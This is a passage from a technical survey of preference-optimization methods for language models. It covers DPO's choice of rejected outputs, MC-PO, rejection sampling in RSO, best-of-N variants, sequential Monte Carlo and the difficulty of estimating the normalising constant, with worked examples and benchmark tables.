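Developers disagree about whether a rejected output should be much worse than the chosen one or only slightly worse. The formula instead includes outputs of every quality among the rejected ones, each at a specific rate. For a reward-weighted target with b = β, the formula simplifies to π_ref × exp(−r), so the ideal source of rejected outputs is the reference model reweighted towards low rewards. In the example, A makes up 79% of rejected outputs and D only 0.4%.

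| Chosen from | Rejected from | How often D is chosen over C | Share of draws that pair C with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| π* at β = 1 | π_ref | 73% | 6.0% |
| π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 1 | 50% | 18.9% |
| π_ref | π_ref × exp(−r), rescaled | 73% | 0.2% |

The last design gives the right odds for C and D but compares them about 27 times less often than the first design does. This would not matter with unlimited data, but with a realistic number of comparisons the developer would learn little about the difference between the two best outputs.

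Won and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from π_l requires the unknown target π*, and suggest approximating it, for instance by iterative refinement with strong teacher models. A developer with a reward model could also reweight samples from the reference by exp(−r), but the reward model would already be a judge.

### Testing the theory on synthetic and real pairs

For the synthetic test, Won and colleagues replaced text with 32 categories. They drew the reference model's logits (unnormalised log probabilities) from a normal distribution and divided them by a number τ to get the target's logits, which made the target sharper or flatter than the reference. They set the logits of π_l to twice the reference logits minus the target logits, which satisfies the condition exactly with b = 1. For each pair, they sampled the chosen category from π_ref and the rejected one from π_l.

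A model that used log π as its reward converged to the normalised ratio q, as the theory predicts. With log(π/π_ref) as the reward, which is standard DPO, the model converged to the target. DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO, even after a search over those four methods' settings. These results confirm the algebra, but they don't show that DPO is better in general, because the researchers generated the data to suit its formula.

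The test on real data is less direct. Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, once with b log(π/π_ref) as the reward, as in standard DPO, and once with b log π. They tried four values of b from 0.02 to 0.2, then used a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers to 1,000 test prompts. Standard DPO scored higher on both datasets. They conclude that the preferences in these datasets encode the information separating the reference from the target, rather than the target itself.

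A simpler explanation for DPO's win could be that the reference model keeps its answers fluent, whatever process generated the labels. The log-ratio version aims at π_ref × p^(1/b), while the other aims at p^(1/b) with no reference model. Xiao and colleagues' very high perplexities when training towards p show how badly text can suffer without a reference model. A more convincing test would check whether the labels' odds match the predicted ratio.

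Won and colleagues tried to recover such a ratio on text to help estimate the entropy of q. They paired outputs from a trained model, as chosen, with outputs from its reference, as rejected, and trained another model on the pairs with its own log probability as the reward. The identity implies that this model should give higher probability to outputs with a higher ratio. The relationship had the expected direction or was flat on only 28% of prompts in one configuration, the lowest share of any they tested, and on 80% in another. They attribute the 28% result to unstable training. Their method also generated the outputs by always taking the most probable next token, whereas the identity assumes random draws.

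These entropy estimates support the paper's other main claim, which concerns the skills DPO teaches. For UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy of the information in the preferences was between 464 and 696 nats (natural-logarithm units), compared with about 374 for the reference model. Won and colleagues argue that learning such diffuse information spreads the model's probability more widely, which would explain why the probability of chosen outputs often falls during DPO. They built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of chosen outputs without raising that of rejected ones. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Magpie-Pro with DPO-PG won 24.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, against 33.8% to 36.7% with DPO, but it did better than the DPO models on factual question answering. A revision from October 2025, *Differential Information Distribution*,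 keeps this conclusion and adds experiments with the model Qwen3-4B.

The difference in skills is an experimental result, but the entropy explanation for it is weaker. Nearly all possible outputs are gibberish, and the ratio π*/π_ref is close to 1 for any gibberish whose probability training barely changes, so gibberish could dominate the entropy of q. Won and colleagues assume that q is close to zero wherever π_ref is, and they describe their argument as qualitative.

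### Rejected outputs as estimates of a normalising constant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, arrive at ordered pairs from a different problem, fitting a probability model whose normalising constant is too expensive to compute. Let h(x,y) = b log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) be the implicit reward of the model in training, and let μ be a proposal distribution, meaning any source that is easy to sample from. They define

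p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(h(x,y)) / Z_θ(x)

where Z_θ(x) is the average of exp(h) over outputs from μ. It changes as the model trains, unlike the Z(x) of π*. Suppose the chosen output y₀ comes from π*. Fitting p_θ by maximum likelihood means minimising

−h(x,y₀) + log Z_θ(x)

The left-hand term is easy to compute. To estimate Z_θ(x), Chen and colleagues draw one output y₁ from μ and average exp(h) over y₀ and y₁. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

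−h(x,y₀) + log( exp(h(x,y₀)) + exp(h(x,y₁)) ) = −log σ( h(x,y₀) − h(x,y₁) )

This is exactly the DPO loss, with y₁ as the rejected output. With several rejected outputs, the task becomes identifying the one output that came from π*, which is close to an earlier method, InfoNCA.

A single pair can estimate the constant badly. In the example with μ = π_ref and h = r, the true value is 3.43, but a pair with D chosen and A rejected gives (20.09 + 1)/2 ≈ 10.5. The loss still has the right minimum, because the identity for ordered pairs holds exactly with one rejected output, but better estimates of the constant can make training more efficient.

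### The sampling kernel

Random draws from μ often produce rejected outputs that the model already ranks below the chosen ones. The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(h(x,y₁) − h(x,y₀)), so a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points has a weight of 0.12, and one it ranks wrongly by 2 points has a weight of 0.88. Chen and colleagues therefore look for "hard negatives", rejected outputs with a high implicit reward.

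Their method, MC-PO, borrows from contrastive divergence, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002 for training models with unknown normalising constants. It runs a random process for a few steps, often just one, starting from a real data point. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Start with the chosen output y₀.
2. Draw L candidate outputs from μ.
3. Compute exp(h) for y₀ and every candidate under the current model, and divide each by the total to get probabilities.
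4. Pick one output at random with those probabilities, and use it as the rejected output.

In practice the candidates are already in the dataset, so only their probabilities of being picked change during training. As written, the procedure can return y₀ itself, which would pair y₀ with itself and produce no gradient. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so h is zero for every candidate and all are equally likely to be picked. The preference for hard negatives can develop slowly, because Chen and colleagues use b = 0.01. At that value, a candidate's log ratio must be 100 higher than another's for it to be 2.72 times as likely to be picked.

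### Benchmark results

Two of the three starting models, Mistral-7B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, were trained on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt from various language models. Chen and colleagues used the top answer as the chosen one, dropped the second to reduce noise, and kept the remaining five as candidates. For DPO, they drew the rejected answer from these five at random. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated six answers per prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model selected the best. In OnMC-PO, an online version, the model being trained generated new answers at three points during the run.

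The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, as percentages with standard deviations over three runs. Another language model, Mistral-Large, judged the answers.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 |
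| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.9 |

MC-PO beat all ten other offline methods in five of the six comparisons. Its largest gains over DPO were on Mistral, but DPO's results there varied so much between runs that three runs aren't enough to establish the size of the gain. The smaller gains on the Llama models are more consistent, and MC-PO's results varied less than DPO's throughout. The kernel added about 30% to training time.

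Part of the gain from online training does not come from the kernel. Online DPO, which chooses rejected outputs at random, also reached 72.6% on AlpacaEval 2 starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it scored 73.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 77.7% for OnMC-PO.

The ablations on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT give better evidence that the choice of rejected output matters. Always rejecting the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave poor and erratic results. Always rejecting the one with the highest did about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available, so the evidence favours hard negatives in general more than the kernel's exact probabilities. Both did worse as Chen and colleagues removed the better candidates. Increasing the number of rejected outputs per prompt from one to three raised MC-PO's score on Arena-Hard from 63.8% to 66.2%, but raised random selection's only from 60.3%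 to 61.2%. Running DPO on every available pair took four times as long and reached 59.6%, so the kernel's advantage doesn't come simply from using more candidates.

In another test, Chen and colleagues swapped two tokens in each chosen output and added the damaged copy to the candidates. The model trained with the copy always as the rejected output won 3.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.5% for random selection and 58.1% for MC-PO. They explain that the kernel selects outputs that are hard because of their meaning rather than small differences in wording. But the kernel's probabilities depend on how much the model has changed from the reference model, and a damaged sentence can be improbable under both models, so it isn't obvious why the kernel would avoid the copy.

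### When the rejected source moves

With a fixed rejected source Q, the pairwise loss is minimized at h = log(P/Q) plus a constant. In MC-PO the rejected source depends on the model, so this target changes during training. The average update is zero only when h equals log(P/Q) for the Q that the model currently produces. Solving this condition shows where training would converge, if it converges at all.

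With many candidates, the kernel draws rejected outputs from p_θ, which is proportional to μ × exp(h). Substituting this for Q gives

h = log(P/μ) − h + constant, and so h = ½ log(P/μ) + constant

MC-PO preserves the ranking of outputs, but every difference in implicit reward is half as large as with rejected outputs drawn at random from μ, because it favours a high h twice. The exact gradient of log Z_θ(x) is a plain average over outputs from p_θ. If the outputs come from μ instead, they need weights that favour a high h, and the DPO loss applies those weights. MC-PO already favours a high h when it samples, and the DPO loss then applies the weights again. With only one candidate, the kernel can't favour a high h, so the differences aren't halved.

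If the rejected outputs come directly from the current model, then Q = π. Solving b log(π/π_ref) = log(P/π) + constant gives

π ∝ P^(1/(1+b)) × π_ref^(b/(1+b))

This is a compromise between the chosen source and the reference. The table shows D's probability at these optima, with P = π* at β = 1 and μ = π_ref. D's probability under P is 0.293.

| Source of rejected outputs | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
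|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, fixed | 0.293 | 0.649 | above 0.999 |
| MC-PO's kernel, many candidates | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.980 |
| Current model | 0.138 | 0.183 | 0.261 |

A small b makes the model overshoot P when the rejected source is fixed, because training keeps increasing the implicit reward until it accounts for all of log(P/Q). If the rejected outputs come from the current model instead, training corrects the overshoot. When the model produces D too often, D also appears too often as a rejected output, which lowers its probability.

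Chen and colleagues used b = 0.01 for every method that has this coefficient. In the many-candidate limit, MC-PO at that value has the same optimum as random selection at b = 0.02, so a fairer comparison would also tune b for DPO. Two epochs of training on five candidates probably leave the model far from either optimum, and the benchmark gains may come from faster learning.

The OnMC-PO paper also proves that the estimated gradient of log Z_θ(x) is unbiased if y₀ comes from p_θ instead of π*, and offers this as an explanation for the advantage of online training. But y₀ also appears in the other half of the loss, −h(x,y₀). If y₀ comes from p_θ there too, the two halves cancel on average and the model learns nothing. If the chosen and rejected outputs both come at random from the current model, the labels are random, and training pulls the model back towards the reference. OnMC-PO avoids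 both outcomes because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplies information about quality by picking the best of the six answers.

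## How are outputs drawn from the reward-weighted distribution?

Several of the designs above need outputs from π*, but a developer can only generate outputs from the reference model and then score them. Rejection sampling, an old technique from statistics, turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Liu and colleagues use it to make preference pairs in a method they call statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO).

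### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any output to the prompt can get. The procedure is:

1. Generate an output y from the reference model.
2. Compute its acceptance probability, exp( (r(x,y) − r_max)/β ), which is at most 1.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Keep y if the number is below the acceptance probability, and discard y otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough outputs.

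The general recipe for rejection sampling needs a number M that is at least as large as π*/π_ref for every output, and it accepts y with probability π*(y|x) / ( M π_ref(y|x) ). For a reward-weighted target,

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the smallest M that works is exp(r_max/β) / Z(x). Dividing the first by the second cancels Z(x) and leaves the acceptance probability in step 2. The developer therefore needs to know r_max but not the normalising constant.

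The probability of generating y and then keeping it is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times exp(−r_max/β). The factor exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every output, so the kept outputs follow π*. The table shows this for the four outputs at β = 1.

| Output | Reference probability | Acceptance probability | Generated and kept | Share of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
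| B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.055 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.293 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.171 | 1.000 |

The last column is π*. The overall acceptance rate is 0.17, so each kept output takes about six draws. This rate equals Z(x)/exp(r_max/β), or 3.43/20.09 here, and it falls with β, from 0.36 at β = 2 to 0.08 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the rate approaches 0.05, the reference probability of D, the best output. If the reference model wrote the best output once in a million attempts, sampling with β near zero would take about a million draws for each output kept.

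Sometimes r_max is known. For a checker that awards 1 or 0, it is 1 if a correct answer exists. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that exact rejection sampling is also possible when the target is the reference model restricted to outputs that pass a test. But it can be very slow. In their experiments, rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws from a small story-writing model to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

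### RSO's finite pool

A trained reward model usually has no known maximum, so RSO replaces r_max with the highest reward in a pool of candidates. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates and considered each in turn, keeping it with the probability in step 2. After each pass, they removed the kept outputs, found the highest reward among the rest, and started another pass. They stopped as soon as they had eight outputs. Every full pass keeps at least one output, because the remaining candidate with the highest reward is accepted with probability 1.

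The eight outputs then form four pairs. Since both members of a pair come from the same source, the reward model decides which is the chosen output. (Liu and colleagues want both members to come from π* for statistical reasons.)

Liu and colleagues' reward model compares two outputs instead of scoring one, so they score each candidate by comparing it with a baseline output drawn at random from the reference model. If the reward model estimates a probability ρ that the candidate is better, the candidate's reward is log( ρ/(1−ρ) ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the baseline's reward set to zero. Scoring takes 63 comparisons per prompt, and labeling the pairs takes four more. They found that sampling and ranking together took less than 10% of the total training time.

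Sampling from a finite pool differs from true rejection sampling in two ways. First, the highest reward in the pool can be below the true maximum. In the example, about 4% of pools of 64 contain no D, and in those pools the sampler always keeps C instead. With real text, the best possible output is almost never in the pool, so the sampler approximates π* only over outputs that the reference model is likely to produce in 64 attempts.

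The second is that the kept outputs must all be different. A developer who asked for four distinct outputs in the example would get A, B, C and D once each, whatever their rewards. As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the best output, but RSO returns the eight best of the 64. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for the procedure assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, and even then only the first kept output follows π* exactly, because the second must differ from the first.

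The settings for generating text also affect which distribution is reweighted. RSO sampled its candidates from the reference model at a temperature of 0.7 (separate from β), which sharpens the token probabilities, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. It therefore reweights a narrower distribution than the reference model's own.

### Softmax resampling and best-of-N

A simpler rule needs no maximum. Generate N outputs, then pick one at random, giving output i the probability

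exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

Statisticians call this sampling importance resampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) calls it soft best-of-n because, with N fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero, always picking the output with the highest reward. When β is very large, it picks uniformly, so its output is a draw from the reference model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) adds that a negative temperature approaching zero gives worst-of-N, a natural source of rejected outputs.

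For a fixed β, the picked output's distribution approaches π* as N grows. The same paper on soft best-of-n proves that

KL(π*‖π_N) ≤ log( 1 + V/N )

where π_N is the distribution of the picked output and V is the variance of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, divided by the square of its mean, Z(x). A small β makes V large. For rewards between 0 and 1, three samples are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the guarantee takes about 55,000.

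This is a worst case, and the true error can be much smaller. The paper argues that the 1/N rate cannot be improved because the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, has a lower bound of order 1/√N. This argument appears to be mistaken, since *Uniform Race* (Shin, Jun and Pang, 2026) works out a case with two outputs where the distance falls as 1/N. The KL divergence in that case must fall as 1/N².

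Shin and colleagues also propose a better rule for the same pool. When the maximum is unknown, rejection sampling requires the developer to guess a threshold. If the guess is too low, every output above it is accepted with probability 1, so the sampler no longer favours excellent outputs over good ones. If the guess is too high, the sampler may reject all N candidates. Their method, the uniform race, needs no threshold. It divides each candidate's exp(r/β) by a separate random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the candidate with the largest result. They prove that its total variation distance from π* is never larger than that of softmax resampling with the same N, or of a form of rejection sampling that uses part of its budget to estimate the normalising constant.

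The table compares the rules in the four-output example. D's probability under π* at β = 1 is 0.293.

| Rule | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax resampling, β = 1 | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.278 |
| Uniform race, β = 1 | 0.091 | 0.248 | 0.293 |
| Best-of-N | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.962 |

Softmax resampling gives D too little probability because most small pools don't contain it, and the rule doesn't compensate when a pool does. The uniform race partly compensates by picking D more often from the pools that contain it. Best-of-N has no β to limit it, so as N grows, the probability of D rises past the target and approaches 1. For a given N, however, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 3.2 at N = 64.

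The advantage of the uniform race may not matter much in practice. Shin and colleagues tested it on answers to mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by an open reward model. They treated a fixed pool of answers as the whole output space so they could compute the target distribution exactly. The uniform race came closer to the target than softmax resampling did, but at β = 0.15 and larger N, the two methods picked correct answers about equally often. The difference may matter more to a developer who needs the right odds between outputs than to one who just wants good answers.

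### Sequential Monte Carlo

All these rules wait for a complete output before they look at its reward, so an answer that goes wrong in its first sentence costs as much as a good one. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) reweights partial outputs instead. In the version that generates text from the reference model, it works as follows:

1. Start K outputs for the same prompt, and extend each by one token or one sentence.
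2. Give each partial output a score ψ, an estimate of how well it will turn out. Its weight is the new score divided by its score one step earlier.
3. Draw K partial outputs from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising ones may be copied several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Continue until the outputs are complete, using exp(r/β) in place of ψ at the final step.

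Multiplying an output's weights over all the steps cancels the intermediate scores and leaves exp(r/β). SMC therefore approaches π* as the number of outputs grows, even when the scores are poor, but poor scores can make the number of outputs needed enormous.

The ideal score for a partial output is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might finish it. Suppose A and B begin with "No" and C and D begin with "Yes". At β = 1, the ideal scores are 1.64 for "No" and 10.56 for "Yes". The reference model starts with "Yes" 20% of the time, and reweighting raises this to 62%, which equals the combined probability of C and D under π*. The sampler can then use most of its computation on the better branch before generating any complete answer.

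Computing the ideal score exactly would require all the continuations, so developers estimate it. Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate the score and call the trained network a twist function. On the toxic-story task, drawing complete outputs from the reference model and reweighting them generally failed to find any story that met the threshold. SMC eventually came close to exact sampling when it used the trained scores but still generated tokens from the reference model. Using the scores to choose the tokens as well reduced the number of outputs needed by orders of magnitude, and the copying step then made little difference.

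The score estimates for partial outputs have to be accurate. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that without such scores, the worst-case computation needed for sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps T. It becomes polynomial if the scores' Bellman error, meaning the mismatch between a partial output's score and the average score one step later, is at most of order 1/T. Intuitively, this is because errors compound. A factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000, but a factor of 1.01 multiplies to only 2.7. Keeping the error that small at every step is difficult for long outputs, and their bound for ordinary SMC also grows with the sixth power of the largest factor by which a score can change in one step.

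One shortcut builds a single output step by step, choosing each step with probability proportional to its reference probability times its score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a version that uses rejection sampling at every step. Zhu and Lu show that a closely related single-output procedure can't get arbitrarily close to π* unless the scores are perfect. They correct this with Metropolis–Hastings steps, which propose a replacement output and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the target distribution.

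Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) skip the training in *Sampling for Quality*. They run a form of SMC that takes little compute and uses only the rewards of the text so far. Where copying has left duplicates with low rewards, they propose new endings and judge them by generating a few continuations. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, ahead of best-of-N and of the same model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. These figures measure how often the method finds correct answers, not how closely it samples from π*. Its target also differs slightly from π*, because the method sharpens the reference model's probabilities.

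When SMC is used to make preference pairs, two outputs from the same run may differ only in their last few sentences, because copied outputs share their opening text. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use the replacement steps partly to restore variety. Drawing each pair's two outputs from separate runs would avoid the problem but take about twice the compute.

### RSO's results

Liu and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now small and old. They trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, using the 11-billion-parameter reward model described earlier. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in dialogue. Their comparison separates two changes that are easy to run together. They trained the same starting model with the DPO loss on three kinds of pairs:

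- human-labelled pairs, made of existing outputs from various models;
- reference pairs, made of new outputs from the reference model and labelled by the reward model;
- RSO pairs, made of outputs that survived rejection sampling at β = 0.5 and labelled by the reward model.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model's answer beat the dataset's answer. The proxy judge is the reward model that labelled the pairs. The gold judge is a different model, PaLM 2-S, trained on the same human comparisons. The third judge is PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few examples.

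| Task | Training pairs | Proxy | Gold | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human-labelled | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 |
| Summaries | Reference | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 |
| Summaries | RSO | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 |
| Dialogue | Human-labelled | 51.6 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| Dialogue | Reference | 85.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Dialogue | RSO | 86.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |

The change in gold win rate from human-labelled pairs to reference pairs shows the effect of sampling and labelling new outputs. The change from reference pairs to RSO pairs shows the effect of reward weighting by rejection sampling. On dialogue, the win rate rose by 23 points in total, and reward weighting accounted for only half a point. On summaries, the total gain was about six points, and reward weighting accounted for four.

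This split reversed when Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model instead of the smaller one. Reward weighting then added 0.4 points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogue in evaluations with PaLM 2-L, so the split does not seem to be a stable feature of the two tasks.

Human raters judged reward weighting more favorably. For each prompt, three raters scored the three models' outputs from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The table shows the average scores and how often a majority picked each model's output.

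| Training pairs | Summary quality | Summary picked | Dialogue quality | Dialogue picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 3.84 | 21% | 3.04 | 15% |
| Reference | 3.74 | 10% | 3.21 | 22% |
| RSO | 4.02 | 48% | 3.37 | 31% |

On summaries, the raters rated training on reference pairs worse than training on human-labelled pairs, although all three automatic judges scored it higher. Adding reward weighting more than made up the difference. On dialogue, switching to reference pairs and adding reward weighting helped about equally. The dialogue result is less certain, because with a different training loss (a hinge loss on the same implicit rewards) reward weighting raised the quality score by only 0.04. The summary result held up with that loss, with reference pairs scoring 3.68 and RSO scoring 3.97.

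RSO also chose from 64 outputs instead of eight, so its advantage might have come from the larger pool alone. Liu and colleagues tested this on summaries by training on all 64 reference outputs, arranged in 32 pairs. The PaLM 2-L win rate was 68.8%, almost the same as with eight outputs and below RSO's 71.9%. The rate rose to 71.1% when they ran a tournament among the 64, in which winners met other winners and each match became a training pair. Like RSO, a tournament concentrates training on high-reward outputs, so the result suggests that most of RSO's gain on summaries comes from comparing good outputs with one another, and that the exact exponential weights matter less.

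In the summarization test of temperature, β = 0.5 gave the highest proxy win rate among the values 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This suggests a compromise between following the reward and staying near the reference model. At β = 0 the method takes the eight best of 64 candidates, and at β = 5 it chooses almost at random. The lower proxy win rate at β = 0 is somewhat surprising, since that setting follows the proxy most closely. One possible reason is that the eight best outputs have similar rewards, so the model can learn little from comparing two of them.

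Liu and colleagues also compared RSO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on the highest-reward candidate and uses no rejected outputs. RAFT's gold win rates were 68.5% on summaries and 40.0% on dialogue, both well below RSO's. On dialogue, though, RAFT did slightly better than DPO trained on human-labelled pairs.

### Accepting whole pairs

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply the acceptance test to pairs instead of single outputs. They wanted a shopping assistant to stop reasoning at length before simple requests. Their reward gives 1 point for a correct tool call (such as the right product search) and subtracts a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty grows with the share of sampled answers that were correct, so long reasoning costs more on easy requests. For each request they sampled six answers, three with reasoning and three without, and accepted the pair (i,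 j) with probability

exp( (Δ_ij − Δ_max)/β ), where Δ_ij = r_i − r_j

Δ_max is the largest reward gap among the pairs for that request. The higher-reward answer becomes the chosen one. The exponential factors into exp(r_i/β) times exp(−r_j/β), so the rule favours pairs whose first answer has a high reward and whose second has a low one, whereas RSO favours pairs in which both rewards are high.

As printed, the formula uses a signed gap, so its results depend on the order of the list. With the four outputs at β = 1, if the list runs D, C, B, A, the rule always accepts the pair of D and A and accepts D and C 14% of the time. If the list runs A, B, C, D, every gap is negative and the largest is −1, so the rule always accepts neighbours like C and D but accepts A and D only 14% of the time. The pseudocode puts answers with reasoning first, so following it literally would favour pairs in which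 the answer with reasoning is preferred, the opposite of the method's aim. The trained models reason far less than before, so the actual code probably uses the size of the gap or shuffles the answers.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, trained with DPO plus a loss that keeps the chosen answers probable. The test set had 2,510 tool calls.

| β | Pairs accepted | Correct tool calls | Average output tokens | Answers with reasoning |
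|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 237 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 233 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 88 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 85 | 17.0% |
| near 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 87 | 13.0% |

Being selective clearly helped, since training on a tenth of the pairs gave better results than training on four fifths of them. The case for random acceptance is weaker. Near β = 0, the rule keeps only the pairs with the largest gap, and its accuracy was at least as good as at 0.1 or 0.01. With this many test calls, differences of less than a point could easily be chance. Only the rate of reasoning, which was lowest at β = 0.1, favours some randomness.

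The added loss mattered more than β. Without it, the model trained at β = 0.1 reasoned before every answer, produced 452 tokens on average and got only 63.8% of tool calls right. Ge and colleagues conclude that filtering alone can destabilise training. These results come from one model on one synthetic shopping dataset.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model family, uses the deterministic limit. For each prompt, it samples four answers, scores them with a 120-billion-parameter open model, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest (best-of-four against worst-of-four). It also drops any pair in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model does not learn to prefer an answer for its length.

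## How do training methods deal with the normalising constant?

Rejection sampling, resampling and pairing all work with ratios of probabilities, so none of them needs the value of Z(x). A method that learns from one output at a time does need it. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

The left-hand side is the implicit reward that y would have in a perfectly trained model. A developer could train a model to match it with a squared loss:

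[ r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

Z(x) is the only term that is hard to compute, and it determines which outputs training should make more probable. In the four-output example at β = 1, log Z is 1.23, so C and D, with rewards of 2 and 3, should become more probable, and A and B should become less probable. Without the constant, the loss would also make B more probable. DPO avoids computing Z(x) by comparing two outputs, which cancels it.

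### An average over rewards

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, but Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that the texts matter only through their rewards. Grouping together all outputs with the same reward turns the sum into

Z(x) = E_{r~P_ref} [ exp(r/β) ]

where P_ref is the distribution of rewards that the reference model's outputs receive for the prompt. Statisticians call this average the moment generating function of the rewards, evaluated at 1/β. A developer can estimate it by generating N outputs from the reference model and averaging exp(r/β). The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals Z(x) on average over many batches.

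The estimate of Z can have high variance. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the variance of a single-sample estimate, relative to Z², is exp(1/β²) − 1. Averaging N samples divides this by N.

| β | Relative variance of one sample | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 1 | 1.72 | about 170 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | about 5,400 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 890 million |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 |

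Matrenok and colleagues put the number of samples needed to estimate the normalising constant at about 10^40 for β = 0.1. This is a loose rounding of e^100, which is about 2.7 × 10^43. Even that many samples would only make the signal about as large as the noise, and reducing the error to 10% would take a hundred times as many. No one could generate this many outputs, so the difference between 10^40 and e^100 does not matter in practice.

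Z is hard to estimate by sampling from the reference model because rare outputs supply almost all of the average. At β = 0.1, most of Z comes from outputs with rewards around 10, which the reference model would produce about once in 10^23 attempts. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the highest reward is typically about 3.2, so the estimate of β log Z is about 2.5 when the true value is 5.

Real rewards are unlikely to stay normally distributed ten standard deviations from the mean, so the bottom rows are best read as an illustration of the problems long tails can cause. The variance depends on the ratio of the rewards' spread to β, so β = 0.1 is harmless if the rewards for a prompt differ by only a few hundredths. If the reward has a maximum, the relative variance levels off as β approaches zero, approaching (1 − p)/p, where p is the reference probability of getting the maximum reward. In the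 four-output example p is 0.05, so reducing the error to 10% never takes more than about 1,900 samples.

### Why the logarithm comes out too low

The squared loss contains log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is biased downward because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Suppose half of all batches give an estimate of Z/2 and the other half give 3Z/2. The estimates average Z, but their logarithms differ from log Z by −0.69 and +0.41, which averages to −0.14.

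Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, prove that this bias exists and is about V/(2N) for large N, where V is the relative variance of one sample. In the four-output example at β = 1, V is 1.64, so batches of eight would put log Z about 0.10 too low. They also warn against averaging the logarithms of the samples instead of taking the logarithm of their average, because the resulting bias does not shrink with N. In the example, averaging the logarithms gives the average reward, 0.75, instead of 1.23.

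### When an error in the constant matters

Suppose the estimate of log Z(x) is off by an amount e, the same for every output to the prompt. Dividing the squared loss by β² turns it into

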